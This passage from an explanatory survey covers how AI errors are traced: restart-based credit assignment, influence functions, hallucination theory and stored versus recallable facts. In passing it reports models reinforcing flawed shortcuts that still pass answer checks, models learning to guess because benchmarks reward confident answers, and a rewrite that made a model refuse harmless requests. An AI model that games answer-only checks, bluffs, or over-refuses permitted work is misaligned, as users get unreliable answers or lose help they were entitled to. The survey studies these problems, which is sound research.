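Without a restart, the record may not show even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a small example, adapted here to an agent with two search tools. The agent uses each tool half the time, choosing according to something its log omits, and it always succeeds. Perhaps the first tool would have worked every time and the second works only when the agent picks it, or perhaps the reverse is true. Both possibilities produce the same log, but always choosing the first tool instead of the second would raise the success rate by 50 percentage points in one case and lower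 it by 50 in the other.

### Letting the model choose where to restart

Restarting from every step takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know in advance which step to try. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, let the model choose that step. Of the training methods described here, this comes closest to a system that finds the source of its own errors.

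The model writes its solution as a series of separate steps, and a program checks the final answer. When an attempt fails, the same model receives the problem and its own numbered steps, and is told that the answer is wrong. The instruction reads "Find the originating step, not just the symptom", and the model must reply with a single step number. Training then keeps everything before that step, has the model continue from there four times, and compares the four results with one another. Only the new text is rewarded or penalized.

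For each problem, the method combines these four continuations with four fresh attempts. Samanta and colleagues compared it with ordinary GRPO and with a version that restarts from a random step, using roughly the same number of attempts per problem. They trained two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten sets of questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Restarting from the step the model chose gave the best result on seven of the ten sets for the larger model and on six for the smaller one. Random restarts did about as well as GRPO, which suggests that the gain came from the choice of step rather than from restarting itself. However, these results are averages over only three training runs, and some scores varied widely between runs.

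On programming problems, the smaller model reached a given pass rate two to three times faster than it did with either alternative, and it ended with a higher pass rate. Its training run took about 1.5 times as long as GRPO's, so the speedup in hours is probably smaller.

Samanta and colleagues compared the model's choices with the step that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, named as the error in the same programming solutions. About half of the choices fell at or before Claude's step. The rest came too late, so the error was still in the text when the model continued. This measure of accuracy is generous, because a model that always named step 1 would score 100%, and Claude's choice may itself be wrong. Still, restarts at or before Claude's step led to success more often. At least one of the four continuations succeeded after 28.7% of these restarts, compared with 16.3% of the later ones.

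Even such an unreliable diagnosis can improve training, because training doesn't depend on its being correct. If the model picks a step that comes too late and all four continuations fail, they all have the same reward, their advantages are zero, and nothing changes. A bad choice mostly wastes computation. Much was wasted in the programming run, where all four continuations had the same outcome in 87.5% of cases at the start and 65.6% at the end.

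According to a mathematical analysis in the same paper, if only one state in ten offers real room for improvement, restarting only from such states cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of about 100 compared with random restarts. This result covers a single update and assumes the restart states are chosen perfectly, so it is a target for better localization and does not describe the trained models.

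The model also gets a lot of help in this experiment. A program detects errors by checking the answers, and more checks on the new continuations determine whether the repair worked. The model only has to locate the error among the steps it has written down. This is very different from prompting a model to revise an unchecked answer, or rewarding it according to its own votes.

### When learning without diagnosis is enough

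All this may look like unnecessary trouble. Developers have trained open models to expert-level performance with GRPO, which makes no attempt to find the faulty step. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give this reply its best form, with a proof. Let p be the share of answers with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of answers, the average advantages approach

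sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

As long as α is greater than β, the first average is positive and the second is negative, so training favors sound reasoning even though it checks only answers. With p = 0.4, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the averages are about 0.72 and −0.48.

The proof has a weakness: it covers the many kinds of unsound reasoning only on average. In this example, 54% of all answers are right, so a shortcut that gets the right answer 80% of the time has an average advantage of about 0.52, and training will strengthen it. Training weakens a kind of unsound reasoning only if that kind fails more often than the model's attempts do on average.

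The evidence fits both the proof and its limit. Wen and colleagues compared a trained model with the model it started from, counting an answer as correct only if a judge model also accepted the reasoning. The trained model did better at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But when Ding and colleagues followed a model through training, about 30% of its right answers had flawed reasoning, and that share barely changed as accuracy rose. Both results can hold because a constant flawed share still lets the number of well-reasoned answers grow. If accuracy rises from 40% to 70% and the flawed share stays at 30%, right answers with sound reasoning go from 28% to 49% of all answers, while those with flawed reasoning go from 12% to 21%.

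Both studies used AI judges to assess the reasoning, and a judge that counts unsimplified fractions as flaws would inflate the share of reasoning rated as flawed. Still, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used a different judge, Claude, on a model from the same family and got a similar figure of 26.28%.

Learning without diagnosis is enough, then, when the training tasks are varied enough to make bad methods fail and people will use the system on similar tasks. In the two-weight network, the second output made the bad method fail. Learning without diagnosis isn't enough when a bad method keeps passing the test. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a question about two pairs of magnets. The model chose the right option but misread the picture, taking two south poles facing each other for a pair that attracts. A reward for the answer alone would have reinforced the misreading. Multiple-choice questions are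 especially prone to this because a model can guess the answer. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model whose reinforcement learning used only such questions, and warns that the model could learn to pick correct answers without mastering the clinical logic. Such a model could then fail on real patients, whose cases don't come with four options.

Sometimes a model's written reasoning has little effect on its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at successive points and measured how much its probability of giving the same final answer changed. During training with rewards for answers only, the effect of the reasoning shrank on 19 of 40 tasks. On tasks where the effect ended up very small, the model learned about as well without writing any reasoning. In such cases, step-level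 rewards and restarts can't be relied on to find the fault, because the model doesn't settle on its answer in the written steps. Yu and colleagues largely fixed this problem, either by first training the model on a small set of good worked solutions or by adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer.

Rewarding the reasoning also removes some of the hidden faults. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), scoring whole solutions against a rubric cut the number of unexplained leaps to the right answer from 175 to 50, although some less serious flaws became more common. When Ding and colleagues treated flawed solutions with right answers as failures, the model ended with better scores on a mathematics competition but improved more slowly at first. Early in training it could seldom produce a fully sound solution, and the flawed ones had been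 helping it learn.

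## Errors that come from the training data

Suppose the assistant that dates the bridge to 1932 learned the year from a web page. Training on that page made tiny changes to billions of parameters, mixed them with changes from other pages, and kept no record of which page caused which change. Data attribution tries to recover the link afterwards by estimating how a model's behavior would differ if given training examples had been absent or different.

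The ideal test is to delete the page, train the model again from the start, and ask about the bridge. If the new model answers 1923, the page was the source. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. Checking every example this way would take one full training run per example. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million short texts. A complete check would take 365 million pretraining runs, and even one is expensive.

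The test would miss some sources even with unlimited computing power. If forty websites copied the newspaper's misprint, deleting one of them leaves thirty-nine, and the new model will probably still answer 1932. Each copy then appears to have no effect, although together they caused the error. Shapley values would divide responsibility among the copies, but calculating them requires even more retraining. Training is also partly random, so two runs on identical data can give different answers to a borderline question, and an investigator could mistake that difference for the effect of the deleted page. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites both problems as reasons why researchers increasingly question leave-one-out retraining as a standard.

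### The influence function

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of deleting a training example without retraining the model. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The method calculates the effect of giving one example very slightly more weight, then extrapolates to removing it.

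Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and θ̂ the parameters that minimize it. Give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that the best parameters now minimize

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At a minimum the slope is zero. At the old parameters R still has zero slope, but the added term has slope ε∇L(z, θ̂), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on z. The parameters therefore shift by some amount Δ, until the slope of R cancels the slope of the added term. For a small shift, the slope of R is its curvature H (the table of its second derivatives, called the Hessian) times Δ. This gives

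HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Every example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/n:

shift from deleting z ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A training example shifts the model's parameters more when its gradient is large and when the loss on the rest of the data has low curvature in that direction. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on a particular answer gives the example's estimated effect on that answer.

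The simplest case is a model with one parameter that estimates a typical value from the data 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12. With the loss ½(x − θ)², the best estimate is the mean, 4. The gradient for the 12 is 4 − 12 = −8 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that deleting the 12 will shift the estimate by (1/5) × (−8) = −1.6. The actual shift is −2, because the mean of the remaining data is 2.

The prediction falls short because the formula uses the curvature of all five examples, including the fifth of it that came from the 12. Dividing by the remaining curvature gives −1.6 / 0.8 = −2, the exact answer. This correction would be negligible for the mean of a million numbers, and even here it doesn't change the ranking. The formula predicts that removing a 2 shifts the mean by +0.4, and the true shift is +0.5, so by either measure the 12 matters four times as much as a 2.

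Koh and Liang tested the method on a fault they had planted in the training data. They trained a simple statistical model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom three had returned. They removed 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving three who had and one who had not, and the model trained on this data went wrong on many children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from the model's weights, because 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. They then calculated how much each training patient had influenced the model's prediction for one child it had got wrong. The four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

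### What breaks in deep networks

That model had a single best set of parameters, and training could reach it. Large neural networks usually have no single best set, and their training usually stops before it reaches an optimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the formula is then undefined.

In the two-weight network from the discussion of backpropagation, for example, the pairs of weights with zero loss lie along the floor of a valley. The curvature along the floor is zero, and the formula would have to divide by it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews the field and describes the usual remedy, which is to replace H with a related matrix whose curvature is never negative and add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. This makes the division possible, but the added constant, called damping, is equivalent to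 a penalty for moving away from the present parameters, and real retraining has no such penalty.

The valley also makes the result depend on where training starts. From w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2, the weights ended near 2.39 and 0.84. From w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, they would end near 0.69 and 2.91. Both networks answer the training example perfectly, but the second output, five times w₂, would be about 4.2 in the first network and 14.6 in the other. An investigator who had also deleted an example between the two runs might easily blame the deletion for a difference that came from the starting point.

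Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. If retraining runs longer, the parameters change for that reason too.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each of these problems contributes to the gap between influence scores and real retraining. New starting points, damping and unfinished training explained most of it. The errors from treating the network as locally linear and from solving the equations approximately were at least ten times smaller in most networks. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate how the model would change if one example counted less while the model's parameters and other predictions stayed close to their current values, rather than how it would change under real retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence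 Functions* (2023) adopts the same interpretation for language models.

This is a reasonable defense if the aim is to list training examples to check, such as those that may have wrong labels. It is weaker if the aim is to find out whether the model would have output 1923 without the page.

Other methods account for the path that training took. If training had skipped the page at the step where it came up, the parameters would have been slightly different, and each later step would have altered that difference. In a model with one parameter, a curvature of 1 and a learning rate (the step size of gradient descent) of 0.1, each later step shrinks the difference by 10%, so about 12% of it is left after 20 steps. In a large network, these methods multiply the difference at each step t by (I − ηHₜ), where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and Hₜ is the curvature matrix at that step.

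Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such predictions with real reruns that left one example out of one step. They found a surprisingly mundane problem. The existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers almost always train with AdamW, a variant that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. They derived a formula for AdamW and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

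| Training run | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) on Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) on Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the example, because each step adds a little more. The estimates are therefore worst for examples from early in a long run, which makes it harder to trace a fact back to pretraining. The reruns are also a narrower test than leave-one-out retraining, because they skip one use of one example and replay everything else. If a misprint appears on forty pages, training uses it at least forty times, and skipping one use leaves the rest in place.

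### Predicting retrained models, or finding known sources

Since nobody can check every score by retraining, researchers test attribution methods in two cheaper ways, and the results often conflict.

One way is to see whether the scores predict what retrained models do. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, define the linear datamodeling score for this purpose. The tester draws random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records every model's output on the same question. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in it:

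prediction for subset S′ = sum of the scores of all examples in S′

The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the real outputs. Estimating it takes 100 to 500 trained models, so it is practical only for small models. TRAK, the attribution method from the same paper, scored about 0.36 on a standard set of small images, much better than earlier influence estimates but far below 1. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis, TRAK's linear approximation adds substantial error but still separates very influential examples from unimportant ones. The formal results cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many modern networks.

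The other way is retrieval. The tester picks a fact the model knows and checks how high the method ranks the training texts that state it. A fact scores 1 if the top text states it, ½ if the first text to state it is ranked second, and so on. The usual measure, mean reciprocal rank, is the average of these scores over many facts. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), an early test of this kind, the best method was BM25, a decades-old search formula that scores texts by the words they share with the question. BM25 doesn't use the model. It would produce the same ranking for a model that had never seen the texts, so its success ought to raise doubts about the test.

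Park and colleagues followed up by comparing TRAK and BM25. On the retrieval test, TRAK scored 0.42 and BM25 scored 0.77. They then removed the texts each method had picked, retrained the model, and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. Accuracy fell by 34% without TRAK's texts, 10% without BM25's, and 12% without the texts labeled as stating the facts. TRAK did worse on retrieval but best on removal because the texts that state a fact were often not the ones the model depended on.

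The influential texts that Chang and colleagues found for their 8-billion-parameter model suggest an explanation. Many stated the fact, but others only reinforced a common name or the type of answer that fits a type of question. For the bridge, these might be pages about other bridges from the 1930s. Retraining a model this large was impractical, so Chang and colleagues gave the finished model one extra training step on each selected text and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. Texts selected by their own method, TrackStar, raised it more than those selected by BM25, but BM25 selected more texts that stated the fact. Influential texts and texts that stated the fact overlapped more in larger models with more training, so the difference may matter less for today's largest models. However, the extra step measures what a text adds to a model that has already seen it, which isn't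 quite the same as what the model would lack if it had never seen the text.

Sometimes poor retrieval really is the method's fault. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so that only their own texts could be the source. With one text per fact, TRAK recovered about 90% of the right texts. With fifty texts per fact, it recovered less than 10%. Part of the trouble lies in the ordinary loss, −ln p, whose gradient satisfies

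gradient of −ln p = (1 − p) × gradient of −ln(p / (1 − p))

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the factor 1 − p makes that token's gradient a hundredth of what it would be under the loss on the right. A misprint that the model has learned thoroughly would therefore add almost nothing to the score of the page it came from. Yu and colleagues switched to the loss on the right and counted only the highest-scoring tokens of each text, which raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. In a removal test modeled on the one by Park and colleagues, the new loss raised TRAK's effect from 8% to 40%. Park and colleagues had reported 34%, far above the 8% starting figure here, so the details of the set-up evidently matter a lot.

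### What the high-scoring examples have in common

To test whether high scores pick out the right kind of text, Sindlinger and colleagues first used retraining to establish what the right kind was. They trained one model on a full collection of texts and another on the same collection without the texts that had a certain property. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, since the ability to answer those presumably came from the removed texts. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring texts for each question had the property.

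The models were small GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring training texts had the right construction. For agreement between a noun and "himself" or "herself", the figure was only 30%. BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share, scored 100% on this agreement test, presumably because the words alone are enough to identify the right texts. Many of the other high-scoring texts were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself".

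Facts were harder. At most 35% of the top ten results mentioned both things that a fact connects, such as Paris and France, and at most 26% did for models trained on Wikipedia. One method mostly returned sentences that mentioned only one of the two. About a fifth of its results were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to a scaling step that favors very short texts.

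Removing every sentence the filter caught lowered factual accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points on one collection and 3.2 on the other, from about 20%. The filter probably missed some relevant sentences, and the models may have inferred other facts from indirect evidence. The experiments also used a single training run per setting and traced only correct answers. It is still unknown whether false answers are easier or harder to trace.

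In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ways a developer can act on influential fine-tuning examples after finding them. For four models, they scored every example by its influence on a target behavior, mainly declining to answer questions that have no known answer. They selected the 2.5% of examples ranked most helpful to the behavior and the 2.5% ranked most harmful. They then deleted these examples, counted them twice, or rewrote the answers and kept the questions. Each time, they retrained from the same starting model with the data in the same order.

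Deleting examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting had strong ones. The same pattern appeared when the target was refusing dangerous requests. On one safety test, where the model scored 0.792 with unchanged data, the results were:

| Change to the selected examples | Most helpful | Most harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count twice | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
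| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

If the scores measured what they are supposed to measure, deleting the examples scored as most harmful would have raised the result, and deleting those scored as most helpful would have lowered it. Both deletions gave a result of 0.784. Perhaps the remaining data contained the same information, as with the copied misprint.

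Luo and colleagues argue that the scores are still useful because they show where a rewrite will have most effect. The third row supports this, since rewriting random examples to encourage refusal changed almost nothing. In the fourth row, however, rewriting random examples did about as much damage as rewriting the selected ones, although selection made more difference on some other safety tests. The most effective rewrite also made the model refuse too many harmless requests, which lowered its score on a test of such requests from 0.516 to 0.252.

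None of this shows that the selected examples caused the original behavior. Rewriting the supposedly helpful examples improved refusals more than rewriting the supposedly harmful ones, so the gain can't have come mainly from correcting bad data. The developer has found examples that can be rewritten to teach the model something new, which is useful, but hasn't found the source of the error.

### Errors with no guilty example

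A training example can cause an error even if nothing in it looks wrong, as when a model picks up a trait from innocuous text that another model wrote. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that even error-free data leads to some errors, which would mean that not every error can be traced to a faulty example.

Birthdays are the standard example. Nothing else about a person predicts the date, so a model can only know a birthday it has seen. Under an estimate due to Alan Turing, the chance that the next birthday question will be about somebody new is roughly the share of birthday statements in the training data that are about people who appear exactly once. The model may remember all of those birthdays, which are used only to make the estimate. If the share is 20%, about 20% of new questions will be about people the model has never seen. A model that answers those questions with a date will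 nearly always be wrong, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one.

The general argument rests on the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Let V be the set of true statements and E the set of plausible false ones, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. Turn the model into a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Test the judge on a mixture, half of it true statements drawn as in the training data and half random false ones, and let m be the share it gets wrong. Then

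rate of false statements ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The quantity 2m is the share of false statements that the judge accepts plus the share of true ones that it rejects. Every accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces such falsehoods at least as often as their share of E. The true statements that the judge rejects each have a probability of 1/|E| or less. If the model is calibrated, meaning here that it produces low-probability statements about as often as the training data contain them, then such statements make up a similar share of its output. Low-probability true statements can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest of the low-probability output must be false. The term δ is the amount by which the model misses calibration.

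For facts without any pattern, the paper derives a bound that uses s, the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

rate of false statements ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays with s = 20% and perfect calibration, a million training examples guarantee an error rate of only about 7.7%, but a hundred million guarantee about 18%. The bound is nearly the best possible, since the paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate is at most slightly above s.

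If no training page gave the bridge's date, leave-one-out retraining can't trace the error to a page. Deleting pages about other bridges might change the answer from 1932 to 1929, but it would give the correct date, 1923, only by luck. An influence method would still rank the pages, because it scores every example it has, and readers could easily mistake the top-ranked pages for the cause of the error.

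The argument assumes that the training data contain no errors, that the facts follow no pattern, that each fact has only one wording, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training data. According to the paper, real models should do worse where the data contain errors or facts have several wordings. Patterns make guesses more accurate. For example, a bridge's design is evidence of its age, so a guess at its date will be better than a guess at a birthday, though it will seldom be the exact year.

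Calibration is the assumption most open to objection. Pretraining pushes a model toward it, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce the loss. But according to the paper, errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no false statements, and it isn't calibrated in this sense. Post-training could make an assistant more like this program, and it often disturbs calibration anyway, as OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 showed. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a finished assistant must invent birthdays.

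The paper argues that assistants still guess because of how they are graded. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that kind of grading, even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores end up training models to guess. The paper proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

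## Errors of stored knowledge: missing facts and facts out of reach

If an assistant wrongly answers 1932 when asked for a bridge's date, it may have stored no date, stored a false one, or stored the right one but failed to retrieve it. To tell these faults apart, researchers ask about the same fact in many ways and compare the answers.

### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) divides wrong answers into two types. In an HK− error, the model doesn't hold the right answer in its parameters. In an HK+ error, it answers wrongly even though it answers similar prompts correctly.

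To sort questions, the researchers had a model answer each one six times under a neutral prompt, once by always taking the most likely token and five times with some randomness. If the right answer never appeared, they labeled the question HK−. If it appeared all six times, they counted the answer as known. They left out questions with one to five right answers because the cause of an error is harder to determine in those cases.

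They then repeated the known questions under four altered prompts. The mildest asked for factual and precise answers, and the harshest put three other questions with wrong answers before the real question. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrong. One of them correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean under the neutral prompt, but placed it in the Pacific under a prompt that asked for the truth.

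When an instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text was added to the prompt, models corrected 9–51% of their HK+ errors, depending on the model and the prompt, but only about 1–3% of their HK− errors. How the questions were selected explains part of this difference. Models usually answer HK+ questions correctly, so almost any change of prompt would correct some of the errors. Rewording the question is still worth trying for an HK+ error, while an HK− error calls for an outside source.

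The HK− label covers both ignorance and stored falsehoods. A model that learned the wrong date, 1932, from forty copies of a misprint would fail six times out of six, and so might a model that never saw any date. Consistent wrong answers suggest a learned falsehood, which should recur however the question is worded, while guesses tend to vary. But a model can also make the same guess repeatedly, so a firm diagnosis requires finding the false statement in the training data.

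Some errors occur because a model doesn't apply facts it can recall, which makes them errors of processing. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a short biography that fitted two scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. For example, a model asked whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity was Fermi or Einstein might answer Einstein because his name is strongly associated with the theory. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

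### Ten questions about each fact

The most detailed attempt to separate missing facts from unreachable ones is WikiProfile, the test behind the comparison with empty shelves and lost keys. Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each with the help of a language model, and put them to 13 models. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form the Scottish band Love and Money. The ten questions about it are of three kinds:

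- Two test encoding, meaning whether the parameters hold the fact. One supplies the original passage up to the point where Paterson's name comes next, and the model continues it. The other supplies the same passage but ends with a question about the bassist's name.
- Four test knowledge, without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, once in words close to the article's and once in everyday language. The other two reverse the question and ask for the band.
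- Four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

Each model answered every question eight times, and a grading model marked the answers. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct + incorrect answers)

and the two definitions are

encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions

known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four knowledge questions

The rationale for the first definition is that a model must have stored a name if it can reproduce that name in the setting where it learned it. The encoding questions do not allow intermediate reasoning, because a model might use it to work out the answer from other facts. Models answer the knowledge questions both with and without such reasoning.

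The table gives results for five of the models, as percentages of all facts:

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

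GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, which were among the strongest when the study appeared in February 2026, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 25–33% (the paper's results section gives 26–34%). In the Gemma family, larger models had far fewer missing facts but more encoded facts that they could not recall.

Rare facts showed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Scarce training data may therefore make a fact harder to recall even when the model has stored it.

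In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model reach what it has stored. These models also gave right answers more consistently when they reasoned, which wouldn't happen if reasoning only made answers more varied and so more likely to include a right one by luck. The Gemma models, which reasoned only because the prompt asked them to, became less consistent.

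### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Encoding requires success on one question out of two, and knowledge requires success on four out of four. This alone would produce a gap. Suppose a model passes every question with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others:

encoded: 1 − 0.1² = 99%

known: 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

The model would seem unable to reach a third of its stored facts, although all the questions were equally hard for it. Questions about the same fact are not independent, which makes this effect smaller, but the invented figures are worryingly close to the real ones.

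GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. It passed all four for about 65%, so the other 35% count as not directly known. That share would fall to 17% if only the direct questions counted, which run in the same direction as the passage, so about half of it comes from also requiring the reverse direction. Whether that requirement is fair depends on how the model is used. Someone who asks when a bridge opened doesn't need the model to also be able to say which bridge opened in 1923.

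Another weakness is that the passage may let a model guess the answer. It typically runs to about 100 words, and enough detail about a Glasgow band could narrow down the possible bassists. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a model select only facts it judged hard to guess, and the answer never appears in the passage. The smallest Gemma model passed for only 14.3% of the facts. This is rough evidence that the passages don't make guessing easy, because a large model guesses better than a small one. A more direct test would use passages about facts that no model could have seen in training, since any success would come from guessing.

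The remaining checks rule out several other explanations. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the pass mark was raised from 0.5 to 0.99. A second grading model, from a different company, agreed with the first on 98.2% of a sample. Eight answers per question estimated the shares to within about half a percentage point. Changing the article's wording to everyday language made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Reverse questions also remained harder when the comparison included facts the model hadn't encoded. These checks make it likely that a recall gap exists, but they don't settle its size, which depends heavily on how many questions a model has to pass.

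### Facts a model has learned but can't produce

An experiment can avoid the problem of guessing by controlling what the model learns. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) invented countries and their capitals and trained two copies of a small 410-million-parameter model. They first trained one copy on 1,000 of these facts written only as statements, in the form "The capital of A is B", and the other on the same facts written in five forms, including questions and short entries with a colon. They then gave both copies identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

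Afterwards, both copies could complete the statements for more than 99% of the new facts they were tested on. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", a form absent from both copies' training, the copy trained only on statements produced the right capital 0.0% of the time, and the other copy 97.7% of the time. Four times as much training on the new statements didn't help the first copy.

Both copies had learned the new facts equally well, so the difference must lie in how they could retrieve them. Practice helped even when the practice facts were false. Averaged over two unfamiliar forms, practice with statements alone led to 1% correct answers, practice that included wrong capitals in another form led to 68%, and practice with currencies led to 94%.

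Jang and colleagues then examined the internal states of the copy that failed, which are the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. They took the state just before the answer from a successful statement prompt and put it in the same position in the failing list prompt. The share of right answers rose from 0% to 96.3%, which means the capitals were already stored in the parameters. The opposite swap blocked recall that had worked before. Because the experiment used a small model and invented facts, it can't show how often this happens in a large assistant, but it shows that a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it.

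*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same fault in 16 ordinary models by giving them only the first token of the right answer. When the answer was longer than one token, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. The hint also makes guessing easier, since anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris.

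To measure the effect of guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions that had the same type of answer. They tested each question with the start of its own right answer and with the start of its partner's, choosing pairs of starts to which the model had assigned about equal probability. The four models continued the right start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This suggests that the models have stored some information about these answers, but the margin is modest, and many of the corrected errors may have been informed guesses. The models also could not easily find the right start by themselves. When one model tried 36 possible first characters, it was usually still more confident in its own wrong start.

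Further training can apparently move facts out of reach or bring them back. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model for a specialized field cut its score on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. This is only weak evidence that the lost facts were still stored but out of reach, because the multiple-choice tests cover different facts and are easier to pass with partial knowledge. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports the reverse: reinforcement learning rewards a model's own rare right answers until it gives them reliably. This adds no new facts and works only if the model already gives the right answer occasionally.

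### Whether a fact has an address

A developer who knows that a model has stored the wrong date would like to find the parameters responsible and change them. Causal tracing is a well-known way to look for them. The model processes text in a stack of layers, and each token has an internal state at each layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the method with the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle:

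1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record all the internal states. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of the tower's name. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace one internal state with the recorded one, and see how far the probability recovers.
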